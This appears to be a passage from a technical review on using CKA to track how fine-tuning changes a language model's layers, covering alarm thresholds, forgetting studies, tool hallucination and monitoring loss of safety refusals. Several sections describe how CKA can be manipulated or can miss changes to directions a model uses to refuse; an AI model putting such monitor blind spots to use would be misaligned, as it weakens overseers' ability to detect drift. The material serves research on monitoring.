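Equal updates can also create change in early layers. SimCSE gives the early layers of next-token models almost no gradient, and Billa suggests that scaling up those tiny updates mostly amplifies noise. In OPT, 1 − CKA at a depth of 10% rose from 0.000 under standard training to 0.818 under the control. The negative SimCSE slopes are therefore weak evidence of why the standard profiles rose. The results for the original objectives are more informative and suggest that larger updates explain some, but not all, of the rising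 profiles.

### Whether the scores can rank layers

Goerttler and Obermayer (2024), in *Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations*, argue that similarity scores between a trained model and its starting point should not be compared across layers to judge importance, and that a single score has no direct interpretation. On their account, a depth profile does not rank layers by importance, so it is not a reason to freeze the layers that changed least.

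Billa's control supports the objection. Under standard training on next-token prediction, the profiles of both GPT-2 and Pythia rose towards the output. When the layers received equally large updates, GPT-2's profile still rose but Pythia's didn't, a difference that couldn't have been predicted from the direction of the original curves. GPT-2's remaining slope doesn't prove that its late layers matter more, because later layers still carry forward changes from earlier ones, layers can differ in effective dimension, and equally large weight changes can affect the output unequally.

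Billa also tested the ranking by placing LoRA adapters in the layers with the largest CKA change. On Mamba, this gave a lower training loss than random placement in five of six comparisons. On BERT-base, it helped with only one of three objectives. Spreading the same number of trainable weights over all layers usually did better than either placement. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues got better mathematics results from training only the middle layers, although the last layers changed most.

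Goerttler and Obermayer propose comparing each score with scores from similar problems, which they create by randomising the dataset in controlled steps. Suppose layer 6 changes by 0.05 when a model trains on the real data and by 0.01 when it trains on a fully randomised version, while layer 12 changes by 0.40 and 0.38 respectively. Layer 12 changes much more, but it changes almost as much on the randomised data, where there is nothing to learn. Layer 6's small change is the one that depends on the real task. The method requires at least one extra training run.

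Depth cannot explain why the same layer scores differently across runs on the same inputs. For example, layer 12 might score 0.90 after one fine-tuning method and 0.60 after another. A profile of scores across layers can also still be used to find where the fine-tuned model first diverges from the original.

### Predicting which layers will change

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) claim in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* that the layers fine-tuning will affect most can be identified from the untuned model. They run inputs through the model before fine-tuning and compute CKA between each layer and the next, using the last token's vector. Most neighbouring layers are similar because they share most of the residual stream. A layer where the score shifts markedly is a "change point".

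To find the layers that fine-tuning affected, Liu and colleagues take the fine-tuned model and put the original weights back in a small group of consecutive layers. They then measure how much the loss on test data rises:

$$\Delta\mathcal L(l)=\mathcal L(\text{tuned, with layers } l-k \text{ to } l+k \text{ restored})-\mathcal L(\text{tuned}).$$

A large rise marks the group around layer $l$ as critical. For five models, each fine-tuned on five datasets, the ranking of layers was similar across datasets, and the critical layers coincided with the change points.

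This test measures how much the fine-tuned model relies on the new weights in those layers, not how far their representations moved. These can differ, since a layer could be safe to restore even if its geometry shifted considerably, and a slight change could be indispensable. The claim is therefore compatible with Billa's rising profiles. Neither study checks whether change points predict a drop in CKA between the anchor and the fine-tuned model, though this would be simple to test because the anchor's own heatmap already contains the scores between neighbouring layers.

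The prediction seems to have practical uses. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the critical layers reduced the loss more than fine-tuning other layers, and that freezing the critical layers cut the success rate of attacks using poisoned training data by up to 40%. In some models, though, a change point may simply reflect massive activations, which can appear within a single layer. If they occur at the last token of some texts, they would lower the score between that layer and the one before it.

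### Fewer trainable weights

Methods that train fewer weights can change the shape of the profile as well as its height. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) train only a narrow band of rows or columns in each weight matrix and move the band periodically. They call the band's width its rank, whereas the rank of a LoRA adapter limits how many independent directions the added matrix can have.

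One study computed CKA layer by layer for RoBERTa-base at ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7 on six language tasks. The anchor was the model after 100 steps of training on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, rather than the original model. On MRPC and QQP, a similar test with pairs of questions, CKA stayed high in the last layer even at the larger ranks. On SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), CKA fell as the rank rose, especially in the upper layers.

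Kowsher and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar tasks need changes in more directions. This is plausible because the anchor they started from had already learned something about paraphrases. But a larger rank also adds trainable weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more directions from that of more trainable weights.

Billa's results show that the training method can strongly affect how much a model's representations change. When Pythia was trained on SimCSE with one learning rate for all layers, full fine-tuning gave a CKA change of 0.94 at a depth of 40% and 0.44 at the last layer, while LoRA with a rank of 8 gave 0.000 and 0.30. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but Billa used the same one for both, so some of this difference may just reflect less learning with LoRA.

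### A report of collapse in the middle layers

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) appears to contradict the upper-layer pattern. It reports that training on coding, mathematics and medical questions in succession damages the middle layers most. The CKA scores with the original model range from 0.41 to 0.61 across ten open-weight models.

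The table of scores covers only the middle layers, so it can't show that they changed more than the early and late ones. More seriously, the paper also reports putting ten closed models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 High, through the same training, with the same optimiser and learning rate for every run. Yet it describes these models' weights as inaccessible, which is hard to reconcile with choosing how to train them. Until someone reproduces the results on the open models, they shouldn't count as evidence about where fine-tuning changes a network. Billa's Pythia runs are better evidence that the middle layers can change most, and they suggest that this depends on the objective and the training method.

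## Following drift across checkpoints

A depth profile compares two states of a model and shows which layers differ. Repeating the comparison during training also shows when each layer changed. To judge whether a change is unusual, a researcher needs to know how much the scores vary between ordinary fine-tuning runs.

### Preparing the comparison

If training has several stages, such as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, each stage needs its own baseline checkpoint in addition to the original model, so that changes from the first stage don't obscure those from the second. The reference inputs, the layers, the rule for turning tokens into rows of the activation matrix, and the point in each block where activations are recorded must stay the same for every checkpoint. Storing the inputs as token IDs is safer than storing them as text, because a later update to the tokeniser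 or chat template could change how the text is tokenised. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, must be off, or the same checkpoint would produce different activations each time.

Numerical precision must stay the same too. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 2,600, the size of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 16. Running the anchor in one format and later checkpoints in another would add a difference that training didn't cause. The CKA calculation sums very many products, so it needs more precision than the model does. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) used 64-bit numbers for it.

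Checkpoints should keep the precision that training used. If 32-bit weights are saved in bfloat16, rounding can make two successive checkpoints look more alike than the models were. When training itself uses bfloat16, a weight of 0.02 doesn't change unless an update exceeds about 0.00006, and a learning rate of one millionth, which is common in reinforcement learning, gives much smaller updates. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this rounding explained why reinforcement learning seemed to change only a few of a model's weights. When they trained in 32-bit numbers instead, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical.

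A simple test of the set-up is to run the anchor twice, with different batch sizes, and compute CKA between the results. The score should be 1 to several decimal places, and any shortfall shows the smallest change the set-up can detect.

Models often change fastest at the start of training, so checkpoints at steps 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 may reveal more than five evenly spaced ones. The researcher can save each layer's Gram matrix instead of all its activations, and later compare any two checkpoints without running either model again. With 500 texts, the Gram matrices of 32 layers take about 64 megabytes per checkpoint in 64-bit numbers.

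### Two curves for each layer

If $X_t$ is a layer's representation at checkpoint $t$, and $X_0$ is the anchor's, the two basic curves are

$$a_t=\text{CKA}(X_0,X_t),\qquad s_t=\text{CKA}(X_{t-1},X_t).$$

The anchor curve $a_t$ measures the total change so far, and the step curve $s_t$ measures the change since the previous checkpoint.

The step curve can miss slow cumulative drift. Suppose each of 20 checkpoints has a CKA of 0.999 with the one before, which corresponds to an angle of about 2.6 degrees. If every change continues in the same direction, the angles add up to about 51 degrees, and the last checkpoint has a CKA of 0.63 with the anchor. If the changes go in unrelated directions, the step curve is the same, but the final CKA with the anchor is about 0.98.

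The anchor curve does not show movement that leaves the layer equally far from its starting point. Two successive checkpoints that both score 0.90 with the anchor could score as little as 0.62 with each other, because each is about 26 degrees from the anchor and they may lie on opposite sides of it. In Wu's N-gram memory model, direct drift similarly stayed roughly level even though the model changed in every round.

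The step curve also depends on the learning rate and on how often the researcher saves a checkpoint. Most training schedules reduce the learning rate towards the end, which pushes the step curve towards 1 even if the total change is large. Checkpoints from different runs are therefore comparable only at the same steps and under the same schedule.

A third useful reference is the last checkpoint that passed a full set of behavioural tests. If a later checkpoint fails, CKA with the last good one shows which layers changed in between. None of these curves changes when the same rotation or shift is applied to the representations of all inputs, so direct drift should be plotted alongside them.

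### Setting an alarm level from ordinary runs

The CKA score below which a change is worrying differs from case to case, so the researcher sets an alarm level by repeating the normal fine-tuning procedure several times, varying only what would vary in normal use, such as the random seed and the order of the examples. For each layer and checkpoint, the researcher records the average score with the anchor, $m$, and the standard deviation between runs, $s$.

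Suppose that after 1,000 steps, the CKA between ordinary runs and the anchor at layer 20 has a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A new run scores 0.89, seven standard deviations below the mean. If the scores were normally distributed and the mean and standard deviation were exact, an ordinary run would score this low about once in a trillion runs.

That probability is much too small, because the average and standard deviation come from only a few runs. A better alarm level allows for this uncertainty:

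$$\text{alarm level}=m-t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1R}.$$

Here $R$ is the number of ordinary runs, and $t$ is the cut-off from Student's t-distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom for the chosen false-alarm rate. An ordinary run would score 0.89 or lower about once in 21,000 runs if the figures come from ten runs, and about once in 650 if they come from five.

The number of standard deviations also depends on the scale. CKA can't exceed 1, so scores near 1 tend to have a longer tail below the average. In the example, the new run is 7 standard deviations from the average on the CKA scale, about 5.3 when the scores are converted to angles, and about 4 when they are converted to the logarithm of 1 − CKA. The run is unusual on all three scales, but the more extreme probabilities shouldn't be taken literally.

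An alarm means that the new run differs from the ordinary ones at that layer on those inputs, not necessarily that the model is worse. The easiest response is to check for a changed template, a different precision or a few outlying inputs, and then to see whether the second measure and the neighbouring layers agree. If the difference is real, the next step is to test the model's behaviour.

A low average with a wide spread can make an alarm useless. If ordinary runs at another layer averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15, a score of 0.35 on a new run would not be remarkable. Each layer therefore needs its own alarm level.

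### False alarms across layers and checkpoints

Monitoring 32 layers at 20 checkpoints involves 640 tests. If the scores are normally distributed and their averages and standard deviations are known exactly, setting the alarm at two standard deviations below the average would produce about 15 false alarms in an ordinary run. Setting it at three standard deviations below would still produce about one.

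The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% in a run of 640 tests, it sets the rate for each test to 0.05/640, or about 1 in 13,000. The table applies this correction to the invented example, with the same average of 0.96 and standard deviation of 0.01 in every row.

| Ordinary runs | Alarm level for one test | Alarm level for 640 tests |
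|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.937 | 0.808 |
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.895 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.912 |

The score of 0.89 would easily trigger an alarm at a layer and checkpoint chosen in advance. As the lowest of 640 results, it would barely trigger one with ten baseline runs and would not with five. Extra baseline runs therefore matter much more for a large search than for a single test.

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary here, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream and successive checkpoints share most of their weights. A researcher can instead compare whole runs. For each run, including the new one, they measure how many standard deviations its score falls below the average of all the other runs at each layer and checkpoint, and record the largest drop. They raise an alarm only if the new run's largest drop is bigger than that of every ordinary run. With 19 ordinary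 runs, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, even if the scores aren't normally distributed or the tests aren't independent.

Few groups can do 19 extra runs, so it is often better to test fewer layers and checkpoints. Choosing four layers and five checkpoints in advance reduces the number of tests from 640 to 20. With ten ordinary runs, this raises the alarm level in the example from 0.895 to about 0.92. The researcher can still plot the other layers, as long as they treat a dip there as something to check in another run.

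### How far ordinary runs can diverge

Ordinary runs can differ far more than those in the invented example. Touchent and de la Clergerie took encoders, which are language models that read text in both directions, and continued training them on French biomedical text. The usual method hides some of the words and trains the model to fill them in. They instead trained the model to predict the next token for 10 billion tokens, then returned to filling in hidden words for another billion.

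Touchent and de la Clergerie computed CKA between the detour model and the standard one on 500 medical texts that neither had trained on, so each score compares two finished runs instead of a run with its anchor. The two models differed by 56.5%, measured as 1 − CKA. As a control, they compared two standard runs with different random seeds. These runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in dropout and in which words were hidden, but they still diverged by 49.7%.

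A reader who saw only the 56.5% would probably attribute it to the detour, but most of it is what two ordinary runs would show anyway. To separate the two, the researchers divided the divergence at each layer by the divergence between the ordinary runs:

$$r_l=\frac{1-\text{CKA}(\text{detour},\text{standard})}{1-\text{CKA}(\text{standard, other seed},\text{standard})}.$$

The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and about 1 in the remaining 14 layers. The upper layers changed a great deal under both methods, but their changes differed about as much between seeds as between methods, so only the lower layers showed a clear effect of the detour.

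A ratio of 44 can describe a small change if the two ordinary runs were almost identical at that layer. The overall figures give a rough idea of the actual size. If they are plain averages over the 22 layers and the upper layers contributed no difference, the detour raised the divergence in the lowest eight layers by about 0.19 on average, which would be a substantial change.

The study has only one pair of ordinary runs, so it can't show how much the control varies. The control therefore gives a scale for judging the scores, but not a statistical threshold for raising an alarm. The margin of ±0.7 points on the 56.5% seems to reflect different samples of texts rather than repeated training. The study also kept the data in the same order, which removes a source of variation that most developers would have.

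Divergence between two runs limits how close both can be to their anchor. If two runs score 0.50 with each other at some layer, they are 60 degrees apart, so at least one must be 30 degrees or more from the anchor, with a score of 0.87 or lower. But both could have the same score with the anchor, and an alarm based on those scores wouldn't detect that the runs had changed in different ways.

Touchent and de la Clergerie also followed the divergence after the model returned to filling in hidden words. The divergence reached 56.5% after 1.5 billion tokens and varied by only 0.6 points over the next 8 billion, so ordinary training didn't erase the effect of the detour. The model also performed better with the detour, averaging 61.6 on eight French medical tasks, compared with 58.9 without it.

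CKA identified which layers to examine, but the causal evidence came from freezing them. When the researchers froze layers 0 to 7 during the detour, the average score fell to 59.3, which was not statistically distinguishable from the standard method's score. Freezing layers 8 to 14 instead left it at 61.2. Monitoring only the upper layers, on the assumption that fine-tuning mostly happens there, would have missed the change that affected the score.

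### Drift while a model learns its task

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) is the study closest to the monitoring procedure. Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small language models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters in their transformer layers, from scratch on Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they computed linear CKA between the current model and the model before fine-tuning. They used 500 validation examples from the same task as inputs and averaged the token vectors within each example.

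The early layers remained stable, while CKA in the deeper layers fell to between 0.25 and 0.49. The models were learning the intended task, so these low scores are not alarming in context. In the largest model, the task score was 65.8 after full fine-tuning, compared with 44.7 when the transformer layers stayed frozen.

Low scores on training-domain inputs can therefore accompany successful fine-tuning, and an unusually high score might mean the run has failed to learn. Griffiths and Musolesi used no general text, so their scores can't show whether the changes spread beyond the task. They also don't report how the scores change over training steps. They repeated the task with five seeds but don't report how much the CKA scores varied between runs.

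CKA was supplementary in this study. The main evidence that the models already represented semantic roles before fine-tuning came from linear classifiers trained on the activations. Experiments that disabled selected neurons tested which ones the models relied on.

### Forgetting an earlier task

In 2020, Ramasesh and colleagues used CKA to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability on one task while learning another. In one experiment, an image network learned to classify five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and then the other five. In another, the categories stayed the same but the kinds of image within them changed. They used the network after the first task as the anchor and compared it with the same network after the second. They plotted the CKA scores by layer, but they don't specify in the main text which images they used to compute them.

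In three network designs, the lower layers stayed similar after training on a second task, while the higher layers changed much more. CKA was one of the main lines of evidence for this, and two interventions supported it. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it. Restoring the highest layers to their earlier weights afterwards brought back much of the accuracy on the first task, but restoring the lowest layers did not.

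The researchers then tested two methods of preventing forgetting. One penalises changes to weights that were important for the first task, and the other continues training on some of the old examples. Stronger prevention led to higher CKA scores, especially in the upper layers. In this setting, CKA changed along with forgetting when the researchers varied how strongly they prevented it.

The paper also contains two reasons not to rely on that relationship. It describes a method that can prevent forgetting while allowing arbitrarily large changes in the upper layers. And in its mathematical model, a network can forget without any change in its hidden layers. The model freezes the features $g_\mu$ after the first task and lets only the output weights learn. A training step on the second task then changes the output for an old input $x$ by

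$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')},\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x').$$

The sum runs over the new training examples $x'$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the loss. $\Theta$ is an uncentred Gram matrix between old and new inputs. Training on the new images changes the network's output for an old image if the network represents them similarly, and leaves that output unchanged if their features don't overlap.

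CKA would be exactly 1 at every hidden layer throughout this process. Forgetting depends on how similar the old and new inputs were before the second task, and a curve of change from the anchor doesn't measure that similarity. The output layer therefore needs a separate check whenever fine-tuning updates it.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues asked why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also fine-tuned a robot-control model. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

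The CKNNA scores reported earlier fit this result, since reinforcement learning kept the representations of Wikipedia paragraphs much closer to the original model's, but they were a supplement. Shenfeld and colleagues' main explanation was how far the model's output probabilities had moved, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathbb E_x\!\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

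Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for each output $y$, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned model's, and the average is over inputs from the new task. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows when fine-tuning makes the original model's likely outputs improbable.

To compare possible predictors of forgetting, the researchers needed many complete training runs, so they used a network with only three layers. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then only to tell even digits from odd ones. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. For each predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained.

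| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

Shenfeld and colleagues concluded that activation change wasn't a good predictor of forgetting. The relationship between the two differed across training methods, so the same amount of drift could accompany different amounts of forgetting. They measured activation change as the distance each activation vector moved, and didn't test CKA as a predictor. CKA might do better, but their result doesn't support using it to predict forgetting.

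In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation, which is lower but still useful. It is easy to add to a monitoring system because it needs only the two models' output probabilities on new-task inputs, but unlike CKA, it can't show which layers changed. The evidence comes from small and medium-sized models, and the researchers note that the relationship remains untested at the largest scales.

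### Mathematics training and tool use

The choice of inputs was central to a comparison that Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) made in *The Reasoning Trap*. They studied tool hallucination, in which a language model claims to use a tool that doesn't exist or uses one that can't do the job. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools. As the model got better at mathematics, it hallucinated tools more often.

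The researchers then computed CKA between the model before and after this training. On mathematics problems, the score stayed above 0.9 at every layer. On questions that required an unavailable tool, it fell below 0.75 in early and middle layers. Someone who monitored only mathematics, the training domain, would have seen little change.

The comparison doesn't show that the drift caused the hallucinations. Yin and colleagues did not test a third kind of text, such as ordinary conversation, so the score may be lower for any text unlike the mathematics problems. Differences in effective dimension or outliers between the two input sets could also contribute to the gap. Repeated runs would show how much of the gap is normal variation. The main evidence came from behavioural tests, and CKA supplemented it.

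In an appendix to the paper, the same starting model is trained on tool use instead and compared with its anchor on tool problems and mathematics problems. CKA fell to about 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers on both, with only a small gap between them. The representation of the training domain was therefore no more stable in this run, which weakens the simplest interpretation. The appendix is also inconsistent about the drift on tool inputs, describing it once as a smooth decline with depth and once as a sharp early drop.

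This second model's hallucination rate rose from the original's 34.8% to 90.2% when no tool was available, and from 54.7% to 100% when only an irrelevant tool was available. The tool problems used for its CKA scores came from the training benchmark rather than the hallucination test, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, it would be hard to tell from a CKA near 0.87 on tool inputs how unreliable the model had become.

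Yin and colleagues also trained a version on the same tool data with the same reward, but without asking it to reason before acting. Its hallucination rate with no tool available was 41.4%, compared with 90.2% for the version that reasoned first. Measuring CKA between each of these models and the anchor on the hallucination questions would be a stronger test of whether the score separates a modest loss of reliability from a severe one, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

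### Three stages of training for robot control

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared three training stages of two such models, π0.5 and OpenVLA: the original vision-language model, the model after general robot training, and the model after fine-tuning on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. It used earlier stages as reference points for later ones.

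The inputs were images and instructions from LIBERO. For each example, the researchers averaged the representations over the image tokens, over the text tokens, and over all tokens, then computed CKA separately for each average. In π0.5 the text representation changed most, while in OpenVLA the image and combined representations changed most. A single score over all tokens would not have shown this difference.

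Each reported score is also an average over layers, which hides where the change occurred. An average of 0.95 could mean that all 32 layers of a model scored 0.95, or that 24 scored 1 and eight scored 0.80. The researchers reworded the instructions as neutral descriptions, beginning "A photo of a robot", to make them comparable with ordinary image captions. This wording is reasonable for studying image and text representations, but the models don't receive it when they control a robot.

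CKA was one of three lines of evidence. In a second experiment, the researchers blocked the models' access to images or text while the models generated movements. Without images, π0.5's success rate fell to 0–4% on four groups of tasks. Without text, it stayed above 96% on three of them and fell from 93.5% to 39% on the fourth. OpenVLA failed completely without text but sometimes succeeded without images.

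So in both models, the representation that changed most was not the one most needed while generating movements. Two models aren't enough to establish a pattern, but the result is a clear reason not to use drift as a measure of importance. Shi, Ren and colleagues advise against treating CKA as an absolute score of visual or language understanding, and acknowledge that they ran no shuffled control.

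### Early warning of lost safety training

None of these six studies tests whether CKA can warn early that fine-tuning is eroding a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. The study of tool hallucination comes closest, but it computed CKA between the start and end of training and didn't test whether the score fell before the model became less reliable.

A proper test of CKA as an early warning would need some fine-tuning runs that weaken refusals and others that leave them intact. At every checkpoint, the researchers would measure the refusal rate and compute CKA on a fixed set of requests. The warning would be useful only if CKA crossed its alarm level before refusals became noticeably less frequent, and rarely crossed it in the runs that left refusals intact. CKA would also have to work better than KL divergence and better than asking the model a few hundred dangerous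 questions, which takes little compute.

The requests should include harmless ones too, because CKA on dangerous requests alone would not detect a shift that moved them all together, as in the earlier airplane example.

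## Testing whether a change in the score matters

CKA can mislead because it can fall sharply while the model's behaviour stays the same, or stay close to 1 while the behaviour changes.

### How the score and behaviour come apart

CKA weights each direction by its variance, whether or not later layers use that direction. A large change can therefore lower the score without affecting the output, if later layers ignore or undo it. According to a proof in *Contravariance Theory*, equivalent representations do score 1 once duplicated features, redundant features and unequal scaling are removed from both.

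A model's behaviour can change even when the score is high, if later layers depend on the original coordinates or if the choice between two answers depends on a low-variance direction. A change that affects only a few of the reference inputs can also leave the score high. The output layer needs to be checked separately, as in the earlier model of forgetting.

### Changing CKA without changing accuracy

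Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 how far CKA can move while accuracy stays put. They started with a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 85.9% accuracy, and computed the CKA heatmap $M$ of its own layers. They then trained the network further, towards a heatmap of their choice:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\!\big(M_{ij}-M^{\text{target}}_{ij}\big).$$

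The distillation term $\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}$ penalises any departure from the original network's outputs, and the sum penalises differences between the current heatmap and the target. Whenever validation accuracy fell too far, the training procedure reduced $\lambda$ to prioritise preserving the original outputs.

| Target heatmap | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
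| High CKA between first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

The researchers trained the network to produce CKA heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In wider versions of ResNet-34, they replaced the blocks in the heatmap with the pattern of a narrow network. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% in one version, from 93.7% to 94.1% in another, and from 93.7% to 93.2% in the widest.

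The training did not specify how the network should change its CKA heatmap. Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network with high CKA between all layers and found that training had moved the representations of some images from a single class far away from everything else. Their theorem on moving a subset of the inputs describes this kind of displacement.

For fine-tuning, the experiment shows only what is possible. The heatmaps compare layers within one network, so they don't show what a depth profile between the original and the manipulated network would look like. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal behaviour, since two classifiers can both get 85% of the images right and disagree about which ones. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't optimise CKA, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter some of these transformations. They worry most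 about models whose training history is unknown. It is fairly clear, though, that if developers add a CKA term to the training objective, a good CKA score afterwards is no longer independent evidence that the model has stayed the same.

The same paper contains an example of the opposite error. It compares a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with an untrained network and one that had memorised random labels. CKA between the networks' early layers was high, but their filters looked drastically different, and linear classifiers trained on the activations confirmed that the features were not equally useful. Much of the high CKA may come from similarities already present in the images, the effect that Cui and colleagues tried to subtract.

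### Deleting information that CKA barely weights

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured how much information a layer can lose before CKA responds. They took the last layer of a pre-trained BERT model, which has 768 features, and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear classifier to detect the sentiment of film reviews from the remaining components. With all the components, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

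They counted two representations as different when the distance between them exceeded the average distance between BERT models pre-trained from different random seeds. CKA crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 63%. Procrustes distance crossed its threshold with about 85% deleted and accuracy at 70%, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%.

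The formula for linear CKA explains the delay. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the centred Gram matrix, deleting some components and leaving the others untouched gives

$$\text{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}},\qquad d_P=\sqrt{2-2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i}}}.$$

CKA can stay close to 1 after a large or important change to a representation. Suppose the variances of its 768 principal components fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Keeping only the largest 23, or 3%, discards 48% of the variance. CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.99, while the Procrustes distance is 0.75, about half its maximum of 1.41. In a layer with an effective dimension of 50, deleting a direction that carries 1% of the variance lowers CKA only to 0.997, even if the model relied on that direction to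 decide whether to refuse a request.

The 97% figure depends on the threshold, which was high because separately pre-trained models are far apart. Runs that start from the same checkpoint are usually closer together, so a threshold based on them would probably detect the loss sooner. A different threshold would not change the order of the terms in the formula, which makes CKA less sensitive than Procrustes distance to losses of this kind.

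Ding and colleagues also ran a broader test that doesn't need a threshold. They collected representations that differed in some respect, took the one with the best accuracy as the reference, and measured its distance from each of the others. They then checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models. A correlation of 1 means the orderings by distance and by difference in accuracy agree perfectly.

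| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pre-training seed | Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pre-training seed | Sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

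CKA did best when the representations came from different layers, where the large directions change. The row on fine-tuning seeds is the most relevant to monitoring. It covers 100 copies of one pre-trained BERT model, each fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs whose sentences share words but where one does not follow from the other. Ding and colleagues computed the distances only on ordinary examples, which did not expose this weakness, yet all three measures partly detected it. At most layers, CKA detected it significantly less well than the other two. With correlations near 0.5, however, none of the measures could replace testing for the weakness directly, and in the last two rows all three were close to useless.

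### Evidence from newer language models

These experiments used image networks and BERT, so they are dated evidence about the models people fine-tune today. No one seems to have published a repeat of the heatmap manipulation or the deletion test on a large generative model. The mathematics behind both applies to any matrix of activations, but it would take experiments to find out how often these cases occur in current models.

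The ReSi benchmark described earlier is the closest successor to the correlation tests. Its language models include SmolLM2, a small generative model, which the benchmark represents by the final token of the prompt (*From Layers to Networks*, 2026). But because the benchmark mostly compares separately trained classifiers at the last hidden layer, a good result on it is little help in interpreting a drop in CKA at layer 12 of 32 after fine-tuning.

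### Where a model changes and where its important components are

Li and colleagues asked whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning are also the ones a task depends on. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task.

They measured importance with edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection through which one component, such as an attention head, passes its output to a later one. For each ordinary input $x$, the method needs a corrupted version $x'$ that lacks the key information, for example a film review with its sentiment words masked. It then estimates how much the result would change if the receiving component $v$ got the corrupted signal from the sending component $u$:

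$$S_{u\to v}=\Big|\,\mathbb E_x\big[\langle\nabla_{\!a_v}\mathcal L(x),\;a_u(x)-a_u(x')\rangle\big]\Big|.$$

Here $a_u$ is the sender's activation, and the gradient measures how sensitive the task metric $\mathcal L$ is to the receiver's input. Because this is a linear approximation, the researchers checked it by replacing the signals on the 400 highest-scoring edges. Performance fell by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% when they replaced the signals on 400 random edges.

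The important edges were concentrated in a few layers. The spread of importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, on a scale where 1 means an even spread over all layers. The changes in attention patterns scored much higher. The CKA curves had a different shape, with the largest departures from the original model in roughly the last tenth of the layers for every model and dataset. CKA scores there were apparently between 0.7 and 0.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly correlated with causal importance.

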